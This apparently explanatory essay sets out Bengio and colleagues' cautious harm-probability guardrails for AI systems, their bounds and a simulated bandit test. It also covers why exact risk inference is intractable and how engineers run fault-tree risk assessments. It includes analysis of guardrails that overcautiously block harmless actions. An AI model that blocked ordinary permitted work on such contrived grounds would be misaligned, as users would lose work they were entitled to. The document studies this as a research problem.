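In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggests that an AI system should reject an action if any plausible theory predicts that it will cause major harm. If the correct theory is among the plausible ones, an action that passes this test is safe, because the correct theory does not predict major harm either.

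In the committee described in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, the other members can outvote the one with the correct theory, but the highest estimate can never be lower than that member's. Some theories are more plausible than others, so Bengio and colleagues need a rule for deciding which ones to include.

They begin with observations that are independent draws from one fixed source. The rule multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its harm probability, picks the theory with the largest product, and reports that theory's harm probability. Bengio and colleagues prove that after some number of observations, the reported figure is at least as high as the true one. Enough independent data will eventually give the true theory the largest weight. Write w for a theory's weight, h for its harm probability, T for the true theory and S for the selected one. Then

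w(T) × h(S) ≥ w(S) × h(S) ≥ w(T) × h(T).

The left inequality holds because the true theory has the largest weight, and the right one holds because the selected theory has the largest product. Dividing by w(T) gives h(S) ≥ h(T).

For the drug, the products are 0.9 × 0.70% = 0.63% for theory 1 and 0.1 × 5.5% = 0.55% for theory 2. The rule therefore picks theory 1 and reports a risk of 0.70%, which is lower than the average. If theory 2 is true, this is about an eighth of the real risk. This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies only after enough data, but nobody can tell when that point has come. If theory 2 were true, it would take about 33 patients, on average, for the evidence to overcome the nine-to-one odds against it, and about two of them would have serious reactions.

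### Data that are not independent

An AI system's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are usually not independent draws from a fixed source. The true theory may then never come to dominate, but its weight is unlikely to fall very far. Bengio and colleagues show this by looking at 1 divided by the true theory's weight. Each new observation multiplies this number by

(probability of the observation, averaged over the theories) / (its probability on the true theory).

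The expected multiplier is the sum of its values for each possible observation, weighted by that observation's true probability. The weights cancel the denominator and leave a sum of averaged probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. So the number is never expected to rise, which makes it a supermartingale.

Suppose theory 2 is true and has a weight of 0.1, so the number starts at 10. The next patient has a 5.5% chance of a reaction, which would lower the number to 2.14, and a 94.5% chance of no reaction, which would raise it to 10.46. The expected value is 0.055 × 2.14 + 0.945 × 10.46, which is still 10.

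Bengio and colleagues compare this to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy the share, wait for that to happen and make money on average. The chance must therefore be at most 5%. Similarly, for any δ between 0 and 1, the chance that the true theory's weight will ever fall below δ times its prior is at most δ.

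Two bounds on the true harm probability follow from this result. The weaker one is the largest product of weight and harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. For the drug, if theory 2 is true and δ is 0.05, this gives 0.63% / (0.05 × 0.1), or 126%. The bound is useless here because a probability can't exceed 100%.

The stronger bound leaves out implausible theories. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories that remain. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound never falls below the true risk. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had proved a similar result, in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, about a system that learns by imitating a demonstrator.

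Theory 2 has a tenth of the total weight, so the doctor keeps it if α is 0.1 or less. With α at 0.05 the cautious bound is 5.5%, and with α at 0.2 it is 0.70%. A doctor who set α at 0.2 would be less cautious than one who averaged the theories.

Even an α of 0.05 provides little assurance. If theory 2 is true and starts with a weight of 0.1, the theorem guarantees only a 50% chance that the bound will always hold. Suppose other doctors prescribe the drug and report the results. After 16 patients in a row without a reaction, the weight of theory 2 falls below 0.05 and the bound drops to 0.70%. If theory 2 is true, there is a 40% chance that the first 16 patients will all be unharmed. For a 95% guarantee, α has to be below 0.005. It would then take 63 unharmed patients in a row to remove theory 2, and the chance of that is about 3% if theory 2 is true.

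A 95% guarantee also does not mean that 95% of approved actions are safe. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) makes this point about a similar rule that allows an action only if every remaining theory of what causes what predicts a benefit. The rule limits the probability that one acts and causes harm, but not the probability of harm given that one acts. A guardrail that approved an action in only 5% of possible datasets could satisfy a 95% guarantee and still be wrong every time it approved.

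### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random selection of ten possible features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count, and an arm's average reward is the number of its features that count. Individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The machine explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds a limit, which is roughly the average reward of the best arm, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

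There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, and each is a theory with the same prior. The simulated player prefers arms with high expected rewards, and a guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of exploding is above a threshold. Each episode lasts up to 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes. Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails. One averages over the theories, one uses the rule for independent data, one uses the α rule, and one is given the true theory, which would normally be unknown.

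The averaging guardrail had no deaths at small thresholds and many at larger ones. It usually earned less than the cheating guardrail, which also had many deaths at a threshold of 10%. This is expected, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion. Some of the averaging guardrail's deaths therefore came from a loose threshold rather than a poor estimate.

The α rule blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, so there were few deaths but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked very little and deaths were frequent. At values in between, it did sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse than averaging.

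The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the α rule with a low α, although for the drug it had been less cautious than the average. When many theories have similar weights, the largest product of weight and predicted risk tends to belong to a theory that predicts a very high risk.

Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. For any α above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. At the start of an episode, an α of 0.1 would keep only ten of the 1,024 equally plausible theories, chosen by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. So the theorem cannot explain why middling values of α did well.

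An α low enough for the guarantee keeps all 1,024 theories at the start. Under one of them, every feature counts, and an arm with a typical five features would probably explode. The guardrail therefore blocks nearly every arm, so the player can hardly collect the evidence that would show this theory is false.

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the α rule's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But when an arm's true chance of exploding was 50%, a large α usually gave too low an estimate. The high overall rate came from less dangerous arms, where an underestimate matters less.

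### Overcaution

The theorems limit how often the estimate is too low, but it can still be far too high. Bengio and colleagues list this first among their open problems, noting that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions.

Suppose we take the true theory of the drug and add "but the next patient will die". The new theory fits all past data as well as the true one, so no past evidence can lower its weight relative to the true theory. Only its extra complexity counts against it. Bengio's proposal uses a prior that halves for every extra bit needed to write a theory down, so if the added words take 20 bits, the new theory has about a millionth of the true theory's weight. It can add at most about one in a million to the average, but if α is low enough to include it, the cautious bound rises to 100%.

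With this kind of prior, α would have to be extremely low. A true theory that took 100 bits to write down would have a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰, so a 95% guarantee would require an α below about 4 × 10⁻³². An α that low would also let in the theory about the next patient and a vast number of others like it. A higher α would exclude them, but it might also exclude the true theory. Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody knows its prior or can work out which α would give a 95% guarantee.

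Applying the same test to withholding the drug does not help the doctor, because an equally contrived theory predicts that the patient will die without it. Both options then have a worst-case risk of 100%, so the doctor cannot use the rule to choose between them. The cautious bound is useful only when everyone agrees that some alternative is safe and little is lost by refusing.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, an idea from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). The agent in that paper plans for the worst case among its most plausible theories and sometimes asks the mentor for help instead of acting. The mentor's actions can provide evidence against overly pessimistic theories without the agent taking the risk. This requires a mentor who already knows how to act safely, and it would not help with the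 theory that the next patient will die.

Keeping theories that the data cannot rule out is sometimes valuable. Bengio and colleagues consider a system that learns about harm from records. On one theory, H means that harm has occurred, and on a second, H means only that someone has recorded it. The two make the same predictions while the records are accurate. Suppose the second theory has a thousand times as much weight as the first. An action that causes harm and also disables the records would then have an averaged harm probability of 0.1%. The guardrail would block this action if α were low enough to keep both theories. But the same α would also keep the theory that the next patient will die, if that had a similar weight to the first theory, and nothing in the data justifies treating it differently from the first.

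### If the true theory is missing

All these bounds assume that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that checking this assumption requires checking whether the system understands the world well enough to predict harm, which is the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. The post still describes the bounds as a useful first step because they make the remaining problems precise.

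Bengio and colleagues say that, for independent data, part of the result still holds if the true theory is missing. The posterior then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth overall, though these may be badly wrong about rare harm, as the engineer's theory A was. If several theories are equally close, the posterior may never settle on one. For example, if a coin is fair but the only theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time, the weight will keep swinging between them.

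Bengio considers missing theories the most dangerous kind of error because they can make a system confidently wrong about harm, while including a false theory can make it too cautious. He suggests having the system learn every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only theories that people have missed too. This would help with known dangers, but not with surprises like the extra yield of the Castle Bravo test, which its designers had not foreseen.

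### Later approaches

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies a learner that, like Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision-maker, judges actions by the worst case over a set of probability distributions, but does not know at first which of several sets is correct. The paper bounds the learner's regret, which is the reward it loses over time by not knowing. A learner with low regret becomes less cautious as it discovers that its surroundings are less hostile than it assumed. But a bound on total lost reward still allows serious harm early on, which a guardrail has to prevent.

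*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a safety filter that keeps estimating how wrong a system's predictions could be while the system is running, and considers the worst case only within the current estimate. The filter improved safety over existing methods in simulations and on hardware. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that conditions in use resemble those in the calibration data. That assumption can fail when the filter intervenes, because its recovery actions may not appear in those data.

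Neither paper tightens the bounds from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. A later paper by Bengio and colleagues, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, bases the guardrail on the posterior probability of harm instead of the worst plausible theory. Its safety result concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, and it defines danger by what the posterior predicts, which may differ from what would really happen. The result therefore offers no protection against a hazard that the available evidence does not point to.

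## Why the exact calculation is intractable

The drug example had two theories and one latent state, so the average was a sum of four terms. Each additional yes-or-no unknown doubles the number of terms. Forty unknowns have 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that evaluated a billion combinations a second would need 18 minutes for 40 unknowns, 37 years for 60 and about 40 trillion years for 100. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more unknowns in the same time.

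### Eliminating one unknown at a time

Some sums with a trillion terms are easy to compute. Suppose a safety valve is either free or stuck each day. A free valve has a 2% chance of being stuck the next day, and a stuck valve has a 50% chance of staying stuck, because the maintenance crew fixes half of all stuck valves each day. The valve has a 2% chance of being stuck on day 1. A pressure surge on day 40 has a 10% chance of injuring someone if the valve is stuck, and will do no harm otherwise.

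The valve has 1.1 trillion possible 40-day histories, but nobody has to list them. If q is the probability that the valve is stuck today, the probability that it is stuck tomorrow is

0.5 × q + 0.02 × (1 − q).

Applying this 39 times gives 3.8% for day 40, so the risk of injury is 0.38%. The calculation takes fewer than 200 arithmetic operations. Each step sums over one day's state and removes it from the calculation. This works because tomorrow's state depends on earlier days only through today's state. Computer scientists call this method variable elimination.

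How much it helps depends on which unknowns affect which. A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of any set of values for all the variables, as it did for severity, treatment and death in the hospital example.

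Treewidth measures how hard a network is, using a graph with a dot for each variable and a line between each cause and its effect. The graph also has a line between any two causes of the same effect, since they share a table. Eliminating a variable removes its dot and joins all its neighbours to one another, because summing over the variable leaves a table that covers all of them. The treewidth is the largest number of neighbours any dot has when it is removed, in the order that keeps this number as small as possible.

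A chain has a treewidth of 1, because we can eliminate its variables starting from one end. Four variables connected in a square have a treewidth of 2, because eliminating one corner joins its two neighbours and leaves a triangle. A square grid with 40 variables on each side has a treewidth of 40, so eliminating them in any order will at some point require a table with at least a trillion entries.

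The running time of the standard method grows exponentially with the treewidth, but only in proportion to the size of the network if the treewidth stays fixed. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag prove in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that no method can handle every network of high treewidth efficiently. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that the time needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. A method could still be efficient for a particular class of high-treewidth networks by exploiting some other feature they share.

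Representing the same problem differently can sometimes lower the treewidth. If harm occurs whenever any one of 40 independent parts fails, the graph connects all 40 causes to one another. But we can consider the parts one at a time and track only whether any has failed so far, which turns the problem into a chain.

### Why the calculation amounts to counting

Such shortcuts cannot work for every problem, because calculating a probability of harm can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The argument has four steps.

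1. Take any logical formula with n yes-or-no unknowns, and let a fair coin decide each unknown.
2. Add a variable for each "and", "or" and "not" in the formula, with a table that says when that part is true. Each has at most two direct causes, so the network is hardly bigger than the formula.
3. Let harm occur exactly when the whole formula is true. Each of the 2ⁿ combinations of coin flips has the same probability, so P(H) = (number of combinations that make the formula true) / 2ⁿ.
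4. Anyone who can calculate P(H) can multiply it by 2ⁿ and obtain the number of solutions.

Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* illustrates this construction with the formula "not (x₁ or x₂), and not x₃". It could describe a plant where harm occurs if neither the alarm nor the operator catches a fault and the backup also fails. Only one of the eight combinations makes the formula true, so the probability of harm is 1/8. With hundreds of unknowns and many overlapping conditions, there are far too many combinations to list.

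Even finding out whether a formula has any solution is hard. This is the satisfiability problem, one of the hardest problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Satisfiability is NP-hard, meaning that a quick method for it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

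Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is essentially because a network can encode any satisfiability problem. In the construction above, P(H) is greater than zero exactly when the formula has a solution.

Counting solutions seems to be much harder than finding one. Computer scientists call the class of such counting problems #P, and exact inference is #P-hard. In *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1993; full version 1996), Roth proved that counting remains intractable even for very restricted formulas. Some of these are monotone, which in a safety setting means that an extra failure can never prevent harm. Harm is clearly possible in such a system, since it occurs if everything fails, but calculating its probability can still be intractable. Roth also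 proved that even approximating the count is intractable for most of these restricted formulas.

### When an approximate answer is also hard

Whether approximation helps depends partly on how one measures the error. If the true probability is 0.1%, an absolute error of up to one percentage point allows any estimate from 0 to 1.1%, whereas a relative error of up to 10% allows only estimates from 0.09% to 0.11%.

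If there is no evidence to take into account, we can easily achieve a small absolute error by simulating the coin flips many times and recording how often harm occurs. The number of runs needed depends on the permitted error, not on the number of unknowns. Guaranteeing a bound on the relative error is NP-hard, however loose the bound. Even an estimate that is always within a factor of a million of the true probability is zero exactly when that probability is zero, so it would show whether the formula has a solution.

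Conditioning on evidence makes even absolute error hard to control. Suppose a difficult formula has n unknowns, and we flip a coin to set each one to true or false. We also flip ten spare coins and one more coin, Y. A warning light comes on if Y lands heads and the formula is true, or if Y lands tails and every other coin lands heads. We see that the light is on and want the probability that Y landed heads.

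If the formula has no solution, Y must have landed tails, so the probability that Y landed heads is zero. If it has even one solution, at least 1,024 combinations light the lamp with Y heads, because the ten spare coins can land any way, but only one combination lights it with Y tails. The probability that Y landed heads is then at least 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. We could therefore use any estimate with an error below 0.49 to determine whether the formula has a solution.

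Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an absolute error below any fixed limit smaller than 0.5 once some variables have been observed. According to Kwisthout, their proof needs only one observed variable and at most three direct causes for each variable. Always answering "50%" guarantees an error of at most 0.5, so no polynomial-time method can guarantee a meaningfully smaller error in the worst case. The same limit applies to randomised methods unless they can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

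| | No evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Hard | Hard |
| Guaranteed relative error | Hard | Hard |
| Guaranteed absolute error | Easy by random sampling, unless the error must be extremely small | Hard for any error below 0.5 |

The averaged harm probability depends on data, so in general it is hard to calculate even approximately. The cautious bound has the same problem, because calculating it also requires the posterior weights of the theories and the probability of harm according to each one.

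A simple network diagram doesn't always make the calculation tractable. *Inference in Hybrid Networks* (2013) proves that when a network mixes yes-or-no variables with continuous ones, guaranteeing an absolute error below 0.5 is NP-hard, even if the network has no loops. For example, a scale might show the total weight of a load that may include any of 40 crates of known weight. We can describe the load as a chain of running totals, but a running total may have a different value for every combination of crates, so eliminating one crate at a time doesn't reduce the work.

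However, Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that a randomised method can quickly achieve a small relative error if there are few observed variables and no variable's probabilities change too much with its direct causes. They measure this change as a ratio, so small probabilities alone are not a problem. In the drug example, an allergy multiplies the risk of a reaction by 300 under theory 1 but only by 6 under theory 2. The method slows as such ratios grow, and the ratio is infinite if a cause makes an otherwise impossible harm possible.

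A guardrail needs to know only whether the risk is above a threshold. But *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) shows that a method that could answer this for any threshold could also be used to find the exact number of solutions. Each answer can halve the range of possible counts, so about 40 answers are enough to find the exact count among 1.1 trillion combinations.

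One proposal is to let a guardrail either block or allow actions whose risk falls between two thresholds. For example, it might have to block any action with a risk of 1% or more and allow any with a risk below 0.25%. The method adds random constraints that each remove about half of the remaining solutions, then uses a satisfiability solver to check whether any are left. Repeating this and taking the majority answer makes an error unlikely. The satisfiability problem is still NP-hard, but modern solvers are often fast in practice. Chakraborty and colleagues report that related approximate counting methods can handle formulas with almost a million variables.

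### Long horizons

The single valve was easy to follow for 40 days. Now suppose a plant has 40 valves in a row, and each valve's state tomorrow depends on its own state and its neighbours' states today. The drawing is a grid of valves and days. Over 40 days, variable elimination needs a table with at least a trillion entries, even though each state has at most three direct causes.

Choosing a plan makes the calculation harder still, because the effects of several actions may not add up. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar, where two delicious ingredients can taste terrible together. Drugs can interact in the same way. From 30 drugs, a doctor can make 465 prescriptions of one or two drugs, but more than a billion if any number is allowed.

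Hidden states make planning harder still, because a good plan must include responses to new evidence. Suppose a doctor chooses between two treatments each week and sees one of two test results before the next choice. A five-week plan must cover 31 possible situations, so there are about 2.1 billion plans. A ten-week plan must cover 1,023 situations, so there are about 10³⁰⁸ plans. The doctor can avoid comparing whole plans by working backwards from the last week. But the number of situations still roughly doubles with each added week, reaching 1.1 trillion for a 40-week plan, and each situation may need its own posterior for what is wrong with the patient.

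*Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2011) analyses the similar problem of choosing values for some variables to make their combination as probable as possible, while summing over the rest. In general, this requires searching a huge number of candidates, and scoring even one can require a count over the remaining variables. The problem remains NP-complete on networks without loops, where the sum alone is easy. Finding a plan that minimises the probability of harm likewise requires a search over actions and a sum over hidden states.

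Other people's responses add more branches. If we have ten possible actions in each round and someone else has ten possible replies, there are ten billion possible sequences over five rounds. The replies may also depend on what the other person expects us to do next, so estimating the probability of each reply requires a model of that person's reasoning, which may include a model of ours.

### Averaging over every computable theory

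Bengio's prior halves a theory's probability with every extra bit in its description. The broadest version covers every theory that a computer program could express, so it would include the true theory if that theory is computable. But no program can compute the resulting average over theories, however long it runs.

We can prove this by contradiction. Suppose some program computes the average. Then we could write another program, the contrarian, that uses it to predict a sequence of zeros and ones. At each step, the contrarian calculates the averaged probabilities of 0 and 1 and predicts whichever is less likely. The contrarian is a computable theory, so it is on the list and has some prior weight w above zero.

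Suppose the data follow the contrarian exactly. The average gives each new digit a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first n digits together a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. But the contrarian predicts all of them with certainty and has weight w in the average, so that probability must also be at least w. If the contrarian takes 1,000 bits to write down, w is about 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the two bounds contradict each other after 1,001 digits. A program that computed the average to within ten percentage points would lead to the same contradiction, because each digit's probability would be at most 0.6, and 0.6ⁿ also eventually falls below w.

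Restricting the list to programs of a limited length that finish within a limited time makes the average computable in principle. But there are more than 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and 100 bits can store only about 12 characters of text. The restriction also brings back the risk of leaving out the true theory.

### What rational belief can require

If nobody can calculate the averaged harm probability, it seems unreasonable to call people irrational for not believing it. Stenseke suggests that computational limits could restrict which problems we can reasonably expect followers of a moral theory to solve. He finds that most problems posed by the main moral theories are intractable, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

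The usual reply is that the hardness results concern the worst case. They imply that any quick method must fail on some networks, but not that it will fail on the network for a particular hospital or chemical plant. Stenseke accepts that an intractable problem may be easy if it is small, or if its difficulty comes from one feature that is limited, as treewidth often is. Methods with poor worst-case guarantees have often done well, and Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that this may be because their users did not need the guarantees or because the problems were unusually easy.

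This reply is convincing when someone can show that the case is easy. An engineer can often show this before starting the calculation if the network has low treewidth, but it is harder to show for some approximations. Kwisthout describes a measure of how strongly a network's variables depend on one another, given the evidence. Sampling is reliable when this measure is small, but calculating the measure normally requires the probabilities that the sampling is supposed to estimate.

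Intractability also shows that standard probability theory leaves out a type of uncertainty. An engineer could know that every coin is fair and which formula leads to harm, and still not know whether the risk is zero. More data would not help, because the engineer already has all the relevant facts and lacks only the time to work out what follows from them. Yet the theory requires a probability of zero for any formula that cannot be true, even if nobody has discovered that it cannot.

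The average can still serve as a standard for judging estimates, even when nobody can calculate it. Perfect play is a similar standard in chess, and players who cannot achieve it can still recognise many mistakes. On this view, the doctor who ignored theory 2 made a mistake because including it would have taken only a few more multiplications. A doctor who leaves out a billion unlikely drug interactions has a much better excuse, but should not treat the result as the full probability of harm.

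Simplifying the problem can also introduce large errors. People often make a sum manageable by assuming that the unknowns are independent, which removes lines from the drawing and lowers the treewidth. For the space shuttle's booster joints, that assumption gave far too low a probability that none would erode.

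## Event trees and fault trees in engineering

A nuclear power station has thousands of parts that can work or fail, too many to add up the risk over every combination. Engineers therefore concentrate on the combinations that lead to an accident. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), became established in the nuclear industry in the 1970s, and NASA later used it for the Space Shuttle.

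### From a disturbance to an accident

The analyst first lists the initiating events, which are disturbances that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and then draws an event tree for each one. The tree splits in two wherever a safety system should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure.

Suppose a chemical plant loses its main cooling once every ten years on average. A backup system should then take over. If it fails, the operators have an hour to connect a fire hose, and one time in ten they do not manage it. The plant overheats only if the backup and the hose both fail, so

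frequency of overheating = 0.1 per year × P(backup fails) × 0.1.

The analyst does the same for every other initiating event and adds up the results. This is the law of total probability again, with each path through a tree as one case. The probability at each branch must account for the branches before it. If a fire caused the loss of cooling, for example, the hose may already be in use.

To find the probability that the backup fails, the analyst draws a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes and joins them with "and" and "or". In this plant, two backup pumps draw water through a single valve, and either pump can cool the plant alone. The backup fails if the valve sticks shut, or if pump A and pump B both fail.

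Five of the eight combinations of working and failed parts disable the backup, but the analyst needs only two minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a group of failures just sufficient to disable the system, so repairing any one of them would restore it. Here, one set is the failure of the valve, and the other is the failure of both pumps.

Say each pump fails with probability 0.001 and the valve sticks with probability 0.00001. If the pumps fail independently, both fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁶. Adding the two cut sets gives

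P(backup fails) ≈ 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

and the plant overheats about once in nine million years. The sum counts the case where all three parts fail twice, but that case has a probability of only 10⁻¹¹. Engineers call ignoring such overlaps the rare-event approximation. It never makes the total for the listed cut sets too low, but it can make it much too high when failures are common. Two independent cut sets with a probability of 50% each would add up to 100%, when the right answer is 75%.

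A large plant can have more cut sets than a computer can list, so the software drops any set with a probability below a cutoff, such as 10⁻¹². This works well when a few scenarios account for most of the risk. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues) attributes about 74% of the shuttle's calculated risk to ten scenarios, with strikes by micrometeoroids and orbital debris at the top. But a million dropped sets with probabilities just under 10⁻¹² could add up to almost 10⁻⁶. Analysts can check for this by lowering the cutoff until the total hardly changes.

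### Common-cause failure

Multiplying 0.001 by 0.001 assumes that pumps A and B fail independently. But identical pumps in the same room often fail for the same reason. A flood may reach both, or a technician may fit the wrong seal to both.

Suppose a shared cause is behind 10% of each pump's failures and always disables both pumps. It then occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001, and each pump fails for reasons of its own with probability 0.0009. The probability that both fail is

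0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴.

This is about a hundred times the first answer, although each pump is as reliable as before. The first calculation left out the shared cause, which is a latent state. Including it raises the plant's frequency of overheating tenfold, to about once in 900,000 years.

Adding a third identical pump would make little difference. If the pumps were independent, the probability that all three fail would be 10⁻⁹, but if the shared cause disables all three, it stays at about 10⁻⁴. A pump of a different design, with its own power supply and maintenance crew, would help more. If an analyst forgot the shared cause in a plant with four pumps, the calculated probability that all four fail would be 10⁻¹², and the software might discard the plant's most important cut set for being below the cutoff.

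Hamlin and colleagues list common-cause failures of the shuttle's electrical power system (1 in 5,510 per flight) and of its auxiliary power units (1 in 7,350) among the ten largest scenarios. The second probability had roughly doubled since the previous assessment because the analysts re-evaluated the failure data. Such estimates are fragile because double failures are rare. If the shared cause accounted for 1% of the pumps' failures instead of 10%, the probability of losing both would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. It would be hard to tell from one plant's records which share is right.

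### Unknown failure rates

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) usually has two layers of uncertainty. In the inner layer, the analyst treats the failure rates as known and uses the trees to calculate the probability of an accident. The outer layer covers uncertainty about the rates. The analyst draws a value for each rate from its posterior, runs the trees with those values, and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a spread of accident probabilities, whose mean is the probability of harm averaged over uncertainty about the rates.

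Two identical pumps share an unknown failure rate, just as two patients taking the same drug shared an unknown risk, so both pumps should get the same value in each draw. If there is a 90% chance that the rate is 0.0005 and a 10% chance that it is 0.0055, the mean is still 0.001, but the probability that both pumps fail is 3.25 × 10⁻⁶, rather than the 10⁻⁶ found by squaring the mean, even if no single event ever disables both.

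The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, presented its results as a spread in NUREG-1150, a study of five American power stations. It judged that nobody can calculate the frequency of core damage with certainty, so it gave a mean, a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles for each plant. (Core damage means that the fuel in a reactor overheats badly, in the worst case until it melts.)

A regulator with a fixed risk limit has to decide whether to compare it with the mean of the estimated risk or with a percentile. Hamlin and colleagues calculated a mean risk of losing the shuttle and its crew of 1 in 85 per flight, with a 5th percentile of 1 in 123 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 59. If the limit were 1 in 70, the shuttle would meet it using the mean but not the 95th percentile.

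The mean is the right number for minimising expected losses, for the same reason that it was right for the doctor with one patient. A regulator who has to assure the public that the true rate is probably below the limit needs a high percentile, which is similar to the cautious bound. But a high percentile can be lower than the mean. If there is a 96% chance that a reactor's accident rate is one in a million per year and a 4% chance that it is one in a hundred, the 95th percentile is one in a million, but the mean is about one in 2,500.

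NRC guidance divides lack of knowledge into uncertainty about parameters, about models, and about completeness, meaning whether the analysis has left anything out. Sampling different failure rates addresses only parameter uncertainty. A scenario that nobody thought of adds nothing to the mean or any percentile of the estimated risk.

### Predicted and actual reactor accidents

Before anyone had drawn event trees for a reactor, the US government relied on experts' guesses about the probability of an accident. In the poll it used in 1957, experts estimated that the worst accident, which might kill 3,400 people, had a probability of about one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, officials admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

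The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) replaced the poll with event trees and fault trees. It estimated that the core of an American commercial reactor would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the study had greatly understated their error bounds. The group still praised the study for making reactor safety analysis more rational and mapping many of the ways an accident could unfold. The NRC issued a policy statement on the study and the review, and had its staff survey how they had used the study.

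The nuclear industry defended the study's numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the Lewis review with earlier ones by the electricity industry's research institute, argues that the results were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper titled after the study's report number, compares the predicted core-melt probability with the record of commercial and US Navy reactors and concludes that it could not be an underestimate. The paper appeared before anyone had looked inside the reactor at Three Mile Island, which had overheated in 1979. Later inspections showed that about half of the reactor's core had melted.

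By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett put the rate at about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the study's estimate, and also discuss other ways to count.

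| What one counts | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Core melts, with three at Fukushima | 5 | 15,080 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Accidents up to and including Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Accidents from risks already known | 1 | 15,080 | 1 in 15,000 |

Benjamin and colleagues treat Fukushima as one accident because it had one initiating event. That makes sense for estimating how often accidents happen, but an estimate of how many cores will melt should count each melted core. Stopping the count at Chernobyl exaggerates the rate because the period then ends just after an accident.

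The last row is the most favourable to the study. Benjamin and colleagues exclude Three Mile Island because the study did not cover inadequate control-room instruments, and Chernobyl because the operators' mistakes were a kind that risk analyses did not cover. The remaining rate is close to the prediction, which suggests that the study estimated the risks it included reasonably well, but people living near a reactor also bear the risks that the analysts missed.

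Three accidents are too few to settle the question. At the study's rate, 15,080 reactor-years would produce 0.75 accidents on average, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. That is some evidence that the estimate was too low. But a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year, so it just includes the prediction. The study also covered only American reactors, whose design was very different from Chernobyl's. Without Chernobyl, there were two accidents, and the chance of two or more at the study's rate is roughly one in six.

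### The Space Shuttle

NASA lost Challenger on the 25th flight of the shuttle programme. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

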